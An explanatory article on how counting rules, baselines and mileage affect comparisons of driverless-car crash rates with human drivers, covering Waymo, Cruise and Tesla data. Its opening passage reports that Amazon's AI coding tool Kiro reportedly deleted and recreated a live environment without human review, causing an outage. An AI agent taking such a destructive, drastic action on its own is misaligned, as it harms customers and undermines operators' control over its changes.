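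The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In both cases, engineers had reportedly let the tools make changes without oversight. The tools had the same access as a human operator, and Amazon did not require a second person to review their changes.

Amazon replied that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission before acting unless users change that setting, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than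 expected.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the main point. Kiro probably could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm if it had chosen a less drastic fix. In its statement, Amazon did not say who or what had deleted the environment, but argued that the same access problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the permissions, but a human engineer with the same access might not have deleted anything.

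Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, among other safeguards. This is a sensible precaution whichever account is right. But if an agent does something similar again, the reviewer may also be blamed for not stopping it.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame the engineer, while newspapers get a better story from an AI that deletes things on its own than from a badly configured account. The experiments suggest that readers may be biased too. They may blame the engineer too much if they think of the outage as a mistake by an engineer and a tool together, and blame Kiro too much if they imagine it acting alone.

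## How can counting rules make a machine look safer or more dangerous than people?

Comparing crash rates avoids most arguments about blame, but someone still has to decide which events count as failures and whether the human figures follow the same rule. Those decisions can affect the result more than how well the machine drives.

From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, according to Teoh and colleagues. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 percent more than the human rate of 4.06. But the human rate includes only crashes in police records, and Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person might have reported just 64 of the 372. Counting only those 64 over the same miles gives a rate of 1.28, which is 68 percent below the human rate.

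### Scrapes and unreported crashes

A *reporting threshold* is how serious an incident must be to be recorded. In 2021, NHTSA set a very low threshold for automated vehicles by ordering companies to report even minor contact. For human drivers, the threshold for a police report is about $1,000 of damage in California and Texas, and $300 in Arizona. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Many people would not report a bump like that.

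In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting automated vehicle crashes, bringing it closer to the threshold for police reports. This makes new reports easier to compare with crashes by human drivers, but people tracking the number of reports over time could mistake a drop caused by the new rule for better driving.

The human crash rate also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a crash. The table shows rates for human drivers in San Francisco, which Waymo's researchers collected from several studies (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*).

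| What counts as a crash | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|
| Police recorded an injury | 3.98 |
| Someone was hurt, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| Police recorded the crash | 5.86 |
| Any damage or injury, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 10.49 |
| Sensors and cameras detected a crash (mostly ride-hail cars) | 64.9 |

A robotaxi fleet with 20 crashes of any kind per million miles would look almost twice as dangerous as people when compared with the fourth row, and less than a third as dangerous when compared with the fifth.

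Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, compared its cars with the human ride-hail drivers in the last row, who had one crash every 15,414 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) says that the researchers who calculated that rate made some assumptions that were not conservative. It also says that they had "high confidence" in a rate for a small area of San Francisco but chose a higher one for the whole city, which makes the robotaxis look better by comparison.

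Many human crashes also go unrecorded, even when someone is hurt. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. An *underreporting adjustment* increases the recorded number to allow for this. Dividing by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that people report, raises the national rate on surface streets from a recorded 1.21 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles to 1.78, close to the 1.76 that Kusano and colleagues used.

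The adjustment raises the human rate by 47 percent because the missing 32 percent is a share of all injury crashes, not of the recorded ones. Adding 32 percent to the recorded rate would give 1.60, which makes people look safer than they are.

Nobody knows very precisely how much to adjust the human crash rate for crashes missing from the records. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites older estimates that people never report 15 percent of injury crashes and that another 9 percent are reported to the police but missing from their databases. Correcting for both would mean dividing the human rate by 0.76, which raises it by 32 percent. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another. The first figure would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and the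 second by 3.3, though the second may be a mistake for 59.7.

For injury crashes, at least, Waymo's reported rate is lower than the human benchmark with or without the adjustment. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the adjusted benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark is about 2.56 and the reduction is 74 percent.

Teoh and colleagues removed minor robotaxi crashes instead of making this adjustment. Their method depends on the companies' descriptions of each crash, and a vague description can make a serious crash seem minor.

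In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this problem by having a language model judge from the companies' written accounts which crashes were reportable. The model classed 20 of 112 airbag crashes as not reportable, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag. It also classed as not reportable nearly half of the crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere in its report. Discarding such crashes makes the machine look safer. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable.

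Using tows to measure crash severity biases the comparison against automated cars. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated car was usually the one that got hit, often while stationary, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Companies also tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, for example because of a broken sensor. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, the ratio was 0.34.

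Counting only injuries can also make robotaxis look safer, because they often have nobody inside to injure. In one group of crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those involving a human driver, 44 percent of those involving an occupied driverless car, and 14 percent of those involving an empty one. He attributed about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes to the empty cars. Having fewer people in danger is a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, but it isn't evidence of how well the machine drives.

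### One crash or two crashed cars

In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is a *vehicle-level rate*.

A robotaxi company's figures are vehicle-level, meaning the company counts the crashes its own cars had over the miles those cars drove. Waymo gives an example of what goes wrong when the human figure instead includes each crash only once, however many vehicles were involved. Two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A robotaxi also drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet, which is one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, although all three vehicles had one crash after 100 miles.

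Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, concluded that robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's researchers objected that she had used a vehicle-level rate for the robotaxis and a crash-level rate for people, which makes people look almost twice as safe as they are.

The researchers are right that the units have to match, but correcting them only weakens a finding like Cummings's and doesn't show that the robotaxis were safer. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so a fleet that appeared to crash three times as often as people would still crash about 1.7 times as often after the correction. Her defenders could say that residents care about the number of crashes in their city, for which a crash-level rate is a sensible measure, but nobody can calculate that rate from one company's fleet because it has to cover everyone's crashes and miles.

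Government summaries often list crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so it is easy to compare the two by mistake. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found a police-reported rate of 2.1 crashed vehicles per million miles, so by that baseline the cars would seem no better than people. Against a benchmark of 4.68 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers in the same cities, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 55 percent lower. Most of the gap between the two baselines comes from counting vehicles instead of crashes, and the rest mainly from the choice of roads.

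Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could also one day make robotaxis look safer than people. Two Cruise robotaxis sideswiped each other in April 2023, and another two did so in May. Such crashes will become common if robotaxis fill the roads. If every car in a country were a robotaxi, and robotaxis crashed exactly as often as human drivers, the fleet would have 1.9 crashes per million miles. Its owner could compare that with the old figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles and announce an improvement of more than 40 percent.

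Companies can also mislead by publishing miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Suppose one machine goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50 percent fewer.

### Counting only the machine's mistakes

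If a company leaves crashes that other drivers caused out of its own total because counting them seems unfair, it has to do the same for people. Suppose robotaxis drive exactly as people do, and every crash involves two vehicles, with one driver at fault. Each group is involved in 4 crashes per million miles and causes 2 of them. If the company compares its 2 at-fault crashes with all 4 human crashes, its cars seem twice as safe.

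Data from Teoh and colleagues show how much this could matter. They judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In the 2005–2007 government survey, about 52 percent of the human drivers involved were assigned the critical reason. A critical reason is not the same as fault, so the last row is only a rough estimate.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
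|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Main contributor only | All | 0.20 | 4.06 | −95% |
| Main contributor only | Driver had the critical reason | 0.20 | 2.11 | −91% |

The comparison in the second row is unfair. The third is fair in principle, because it is reasonable to compare how often each side causes a crash if the same standard applies to both. It still favours Waymo more than the first does, because the machine has more control over the crashes it might cause.

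It is difficult to apply the same standard to people and machines when the automated car's company writes the only detailed account of a crash. Jang examined 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' accounts identified only 7 of them as such, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only which parts of the vehicles touched. Hitting another vehicle does not prove fault, but anyone assigning fault from those accounts would be relying on descriptions that favour the machine.

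Counting only at-fault crashes can also hide bad driving that makes other people crash, such as braking for no reason. Goodall found in earlier work that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars at five times the rate for human-driven cars. Much of the difference may have come from the amount of city driving in the tests, but a count of at-fault crashes would have left out nearly all of the evidence.

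Another example is the crash that led to Cruise's downfall, which would have been excluded by a filter based only on who started the crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

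Waymo counts crashes in its main comparison regardless of fault, but it leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records normally omit untouched vehicles too. So if a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither Waymo's total nor the police total will include the robotaxi. This exclusion is fair only if robotaxis and people cause such crashes equally often.

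Readers of a list of robotaxi crashes can make the opposite mistake and assume that the robotaxi caused each one. In 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the Waymo car was stationary.

### Tesla and the freeway

Tesla has published crash rates for years, and its comparisons have several of these problems. According to figures for 2024 quoted by The Autopian, a car website, Tesla drivers had one crash every 6.88 million miles with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, and one every 1.45 million miles without it. Tesla put the American average at one crash every 670,000 miles, using government data from 2022. These figures suggest that a Tesla on Autopilot crashes about a tenth as often as the average American car.

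Road type explains part of the difference between crash rates with and without Autopilot. People have used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. Goodall examined Tesla's reports from 2018 to early 2021, when crashes per mile were on average 43 percent lower with Autopilot than with only features such as automatic emergency braking. To estimate how much of this driving was on freeways, he used a study in which drivers did 93 percent of their Autopilot miles and 30 percent of their other miles there. In a separate study of American drivers, the crash rate was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

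These numbers are enough to calculate how a useless Autopilot would have looked. If the freeway crash rate is 1, the rate elsewhere is 2.01, and the averages are:

- with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The first is 37 percent lower than the second, even though Autopilot has no effect in this calculation. After Goodall adjusted Tesla's own figures for road type, the 43 percent advantage shrank to 10 percent. The adjustment is rough, because the road mix came from 25 Teslas driven largely around Boston, and the study treated any road with a speed limit of at least 55 mph as a freeway. But it shows that most of the apparent benefit could have come from differences in road type.

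Tesla owners also differ from other drivers. In a 2018 survey, fewer than 1 percent of them were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed American drivers. That age group has the highest crash rate. Goodall found that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11 percent. He did not adjust for the cars themselves. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and newer cars tend to have better safety equipment.

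The size of this vehicle effect varies. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims than all human-driven vehicles and 86 percent fewer than the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage in that study.

Tesla also uses its own definition of a crash, counting an incident only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. It says this includes nearly any crash at 12 mph or more. In the study that Goodall used for road types, airbags deployed 27 times per 100 million miles, and crashes serious enough for a police report were about 25 times as common. Tesla's definition probably falls between these two measures. Goodall considered the definition too unclear to compare Tesla's rates directly with the general public's, so the tenfold difference is weak evidence about Autopilot's safety.

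Even Tesla's comparison of its own cars became harder to interpret in January 2023, when the company revised its past reports. The old reports divided driving without Autopilot into miles with and without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The revised reports combined the two categories. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old and new versions, including their crash rates per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2021.

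| Type of driving | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Without Autopilot, with active safety features | 48.8 | |
| Without Autopilot or active safety features | 102.2 | |
| All driving without Autopilot | | 101.6 |

The combined rate is almost the same as the old rate without safety features, which would make sense only if nearly all drivers had turned the features off. But Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns itself on at the start of every drive. A study of cars from several manufacturers found that owners had left 93 percent of similar systems on.

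In eight of the 11 quarters with both sets of figures, the combined rate was higher than either of the rates it was supposed to combine. An average cannot be higher than all the numbers in it, so Tesla must have changed the underlying data too. The company said it had found duplicate reports, incorrect mileage and incidents in which no restraint deployed. Goodall considered several other explanations, including missing data on crashes with the safety features on, but could not settle on one.

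The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Before the revision, Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was 51 percent lower than the rate for driving with safety features. It was 79 percent lower than the rate for the new combined category. In the reports that Goodall studied, Tesla also gave only the average miles between crashes, not the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders could not calculate confidence intervals.

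In January 2017, NHTSA claimed that Tesla's rate of airbag crashes had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. According to *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s*, researchers sued for the data, repeated the analysis and found that the claim was not well-founded because of problems with the mileage figures. An error in the mileage affects a crash rate as much as an error in the number of crashes, but people are less likely to notice it.

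Where a machine drives can also make it look worse. San Francisco's human drivers have 3.98 recorded injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, compared with 1.21 nationally. A robotaxi that drove only in San Francisco and was as safe as the human drivers there would look more than three times as dangerous as the average American driver. Waymo therefore uses local benchmarks and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, have calculated separate human rates for freeways and surface streets, which researchers will need as robotaxis begin to use freeways.

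### Crashes that a supervisor prevented

By April 2013, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had travelled more than 435,000 miles on public roads with one crash, which Google said happened while a person was driving. But *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) points out that test drivers supervised the cars closely and had to step in when something dangerous happened.

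People close to the project said the car could go 50,000 miles on freeways without needing help. If it had done equally well everywhere, the drivers would have stepped in about nine times in 435,000 miles. If three of those nine incidents would otherwise have ended in a crash, the unsupervised rate would have been about 6.9 crashes per million miles, slightly worse than the 6.3 that Goodall's figures imply for human drivers in 2009, including unreported crashes. If all nine would have ended in a crash, the rate would have been about 21, compared with the software's official record of zero.

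Tesla's figures have the same limitation, because a driver must supervise Autopilot. Drivers also often turn it off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway. Those are riskier moments, and any resulting crashes may be counted under human driving.

The counting rule matters most when the driver takes over too late. Suppose a machine and human drivers cover the same distance and have 10 crashes each, but in three of the machine's crashes a human driver took over just before impact. If those three count as human crashes, the machine has 7 and people have 13, so the machine seems 46 percent safer even though the two are equally safe.

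If a person takes over from the automation just before a crash, the crash may be counted as human driving. To prevent this, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window for driverless systems. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated if a supervisor had switched the automation off to avoid an imminent collision. These rules include crashes that happen despite a late takeover, but they can't count crashes that a takeover prevented.

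Kusano and colleagues excluded Waymo's supervised driving because they could not separate the software's contribution from the supervisor's. Counting only driverless miles removes the effect of a person at the wheel, though remote assistants may still prevent some failures.

### How many miles without a death are enough?

Luck matters most with deaths, because they are so rare. Researchers usually estimate its role with the *Poisson model*, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet drives N miles and its true rate is r deaths per mile, the expected number of deaths is r × N. According to the model, the probability of having no deaths is

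e^(−r × N)

where e is about 2.718. With one expected death, the probability of having none is 37 percent. With three, it is 5 percent.

If a fleet has driven N miles without a death, we can set the probability of that record at 5 percent and solve for the death rate, r. This gives r × N = 3.0, or r = 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A fleet with a higher death rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the upper limit is about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, two and a half times the average American rate for 2024.

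The upper limit for Northam's crash rate was about 3.7/N, a little higher than the rule of three gives, because that confidence interval was two-sided. It allowed a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows the whole 5 percent at the top.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, used this reasoning to ask how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove themselves. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet would need

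N = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) = 275 million miles

without a single death. As Goodall notes, that would take 100 cars driving continuously for 12.5 years, which works out to an average speed of about 25 mph.

The required distance falls as the human death rate rises. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the rates for 2019 and 2022, and Defant cites the official rate for 2024.

| Year of the human baseline | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
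|---|---|---|
| 2013, used by Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2019 | 1.11 | 270 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 | 224 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |

A fleet that reached 252 million miles without a death would have shown only that it was probably no worse than the average driver. Surveys suggest that customers may want automated vehicles to crash four or five times less often than people. To show a death rate four times lower, a fleet would need about 1 billion miles without a death. A fleet with one death would need about 400 million miles, rather than 252 million, to show that it was no worse than average.

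Small numbers can make a machine look worse, too. If a new fleet has one death in its first 10 million miles, its rate is 10 per 100 million, more than eight times the human average. But a fleet as safe as the average driver would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one death in that distance. When a fleet is small, chance can also distort the rates of more common crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there, so the 95 percent interval around its rate of 3.6 per million miles runs from about 0.4 to 13.

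The Poisson model's assumptions fit automated vehicles imperfectly. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent. The death rate is not constant, because companies keep changing the software. Miles driven before an update can make the current cars look more dangerous than they are, or hide a dangerous fault that the update introduced. A fault could also affect every car in the fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers rarely all start making the same mistake at once.

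The unit also affects how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used deaths per mile, but a company would normally count how many of its own vehicles were in fatal crashes. Goodall's paper on crash ethics gives a 2009 rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash every 65 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95 percent confidence that it matches that rate by driving about 195 million miles without a fatal crash. This is fewer miles than a deaths-per-mile comparison requires, because a single death often involves two or more vehicles. Goodall reported 300 million miles, using a calculation by Smith that requires 99 percent confidence.

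Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, slightly more than the 252 million in the table. But the table's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, compared with the national average, which includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately in the places where it operates, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. Its human benchmark for the combined group is 0.21 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet with no such crashes would need only about 14 million miles to show that it was no worse than people.

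## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers, at least on the city streets where the company operates. The two strongest sources are Waymo's own data, which cover the most miles, and the Insurance Institute's July 2026 study, in which outside researchers decided which crashes to count. Both show large reductions in crashes, although their results for San Francisco differ sharply.

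### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage differences from its human benchmarks and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the crash counts.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
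|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmarks from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They increase the injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but don't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. People probably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these two benchmarks may slightly understate how often human drivers have them.

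The researchers also adjust for where in each county the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the average people would have on the same mix of streets. A fleet with 4 injury crashes per million miles would look 43 percent worse than people before the adjustment and 23 percent better after it.

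Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and robotaxis, like other taxis, probably do a larger share of their driving at those hours than most cars do. If so, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have affected it considerably. The Poisson model from the previous section gives a range for the average number of serious crashes that such a fleet would have over this distance. The range runs from 0.62, where three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, to 8.77, where three or fewer would be equally rare. These averages are about 1 and 15 percent of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent, if the benchmark is right.

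The count could also be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publishing. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would be 90 percent, with an interval of 77 to 96 percent. Waymo would have to be missing about 40 serious crashes before chance could plausibly explain the difference.

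*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a 92 percent reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles, and EVwire reports 94 percent at 220 million, a figure unrelated to the crash survey's 94 percent. Both reductions, like the earlier one, are consistent with the same three crashes, which suggests that Waymo has had no more crashes of this kind in its latest 100 million miles. At its earlier rate it would have had about two, so none isn't very surprising, but some recent crashes may still be waiting for a police report.

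### Which crashes the cars avoid

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers by type of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo now publishes the same kind of breakdown for all of its miles. These are the results for crashes that injured someone.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
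| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. Nearly half of the injury crashes it still had were front-to-rear collisions, and in the Insurance Institute's data the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

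The advantage is also less clear for head-on crashes. Waymo had nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and chance could explain that difference.

### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with the crash reports that all companies testing or running highly automated cars filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors, for example, owned Cruise and filed its own copy of each Cruise report.

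| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the Waymo car | 64 |

The researchers cut the 977 incidents to 736 by removing those on private property, those in which a person was driving, and events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two incidents because the companies' accounts were too incomplete to judge.

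The next step, deciding what a reasonable person would have reported, required more judgement. For example, the three researchers considered a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

The researchers' judgements fit the limited evidence on police involvement, which the companies' reports mentioned in 68 percent of the crashes that the researchers had classed as reportable, 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the rest.

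Mistakes at this stage could change how large the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate appears. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 39 were "maybes", and leaving those out would make Waymo's rate 88 percent lower than the human one instead of 68 percent. The researchers rejected another 308 driverless Waymo crashes. If the police were also involved in 16 percent of those, and all of that 16 percent belonged in the comparison, Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate of 4.06. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 140 of the 308.

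The results vary a lot by city. The rates come from Teoh and colleagues. The intervals below use the Poisson model and treat the human rates as exact.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
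| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

Austin's two crashes came from only 555,000 driverless miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The San Francisco result is stronger evidence because it is based on 25 crashes, though its interval only just excludes no difference.

Combining the cities only slightly exaggerated Waymo's advantage. Waymo did about a third of its driving in the San Francisco area, which had the lowest human crash rate, while most of the human miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles. If we weight each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, the human average falls from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 percent.

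A Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 Waymo crashes and may have been in another five, for a combined 16 percent. The combined share for Cruise was nine of 41, or 22 percent. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the 82 percent in Waymo's own data. The studies agree less well on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from about 60 percent fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's own data show 86 percent fewer, but they cover over five times the distance and include only crashes with injuries. The three crashes may include trivial contact, which companies had to report.

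The Insurance Institute paid for its own study, but the two sources are not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage data and the companies' accounts of crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with several Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

Waymo reports that its cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76 percent.

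Most of the remaining gap is because the studies define San Francisco differently. The table shows the Insurance Institute's injury rates for human drivers divided by 0.68, the figure Waymo uses to allow for unreported crashes.

| City | Institute's human injury rate | After the adjustment | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
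| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources give almost identical human crash rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. During the study period, Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County, the dense northern end of the peninsula. Teoh and colleagues compared them with human drivers across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. They acknowledge the mismatch but used urban areas because these are easy to define and match the federal mileage data.

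Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match here, because it covers the streets where the cars were driving. Kusano and colleagues earlier put the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 5.86 police-recorded crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute's rate of 1.56 for Waymo is 73 percent lower than that, close to its results in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Police records may also explain some of the difference. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the 35 percent could reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported. The human data support this. About 53 percent of the recorded crashes in the San Francisco area injured someone, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles, although both are in California and have the same $1,000 threshold. Most likely, more of San Francisco's minor crashes go unrecorded. If the area had the same ratio of minor to injury crashes as Los Angeles,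 its human rate would be 2.94 instead of 2.40, and Waymo's advantage would grow from 35 to 47 percent.

The mileage estimates are another possible source of error. Official estimates of human driving in the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. If the increase did not happen, the human crash rate for 2024 is too low, which would make the comparison less favorable to Waymo, since it did most of its San Francisco driving that year.

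Even using the figures least favourable to Waymo from both sources, its injury crash rate is 47 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo's own count is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, and the Insurance Institute's unadjusted human rate is 1.27 for the wider area.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, studied Waymo's safety using liability claims, in which someone asks another driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. These claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police or on how Waymo described the crash. According to Waymo, which collaborated on the research, over 3.8 million miles its cars had no injury claims and 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

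A larger study covered 25.3 million miles and added a comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

| Type of claim | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with the newest cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | −88% | −86% |
| Injury | −92% | −90% |

People normally claim against the driver they hold responsible, so these figures are closer to a count of at-fault crashes. That favours a car that rarely causes crashes, which probably helps explain why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the 81 or 82 percent reduction in injury crashes.

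### Can we trust the mileage?

All of these comparisons, including Swiss Re's, use mileage that Waymo supplied. No federal rule requires companies to report it. If Waymo overstated its miles, its cars would look safer than they are.

However, only a very large overstatement of Waymo's mileage would change this conclusion. The 64 crashes in the Insurance Institute's study would match the human rate if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would match the company's own benchmark if it had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

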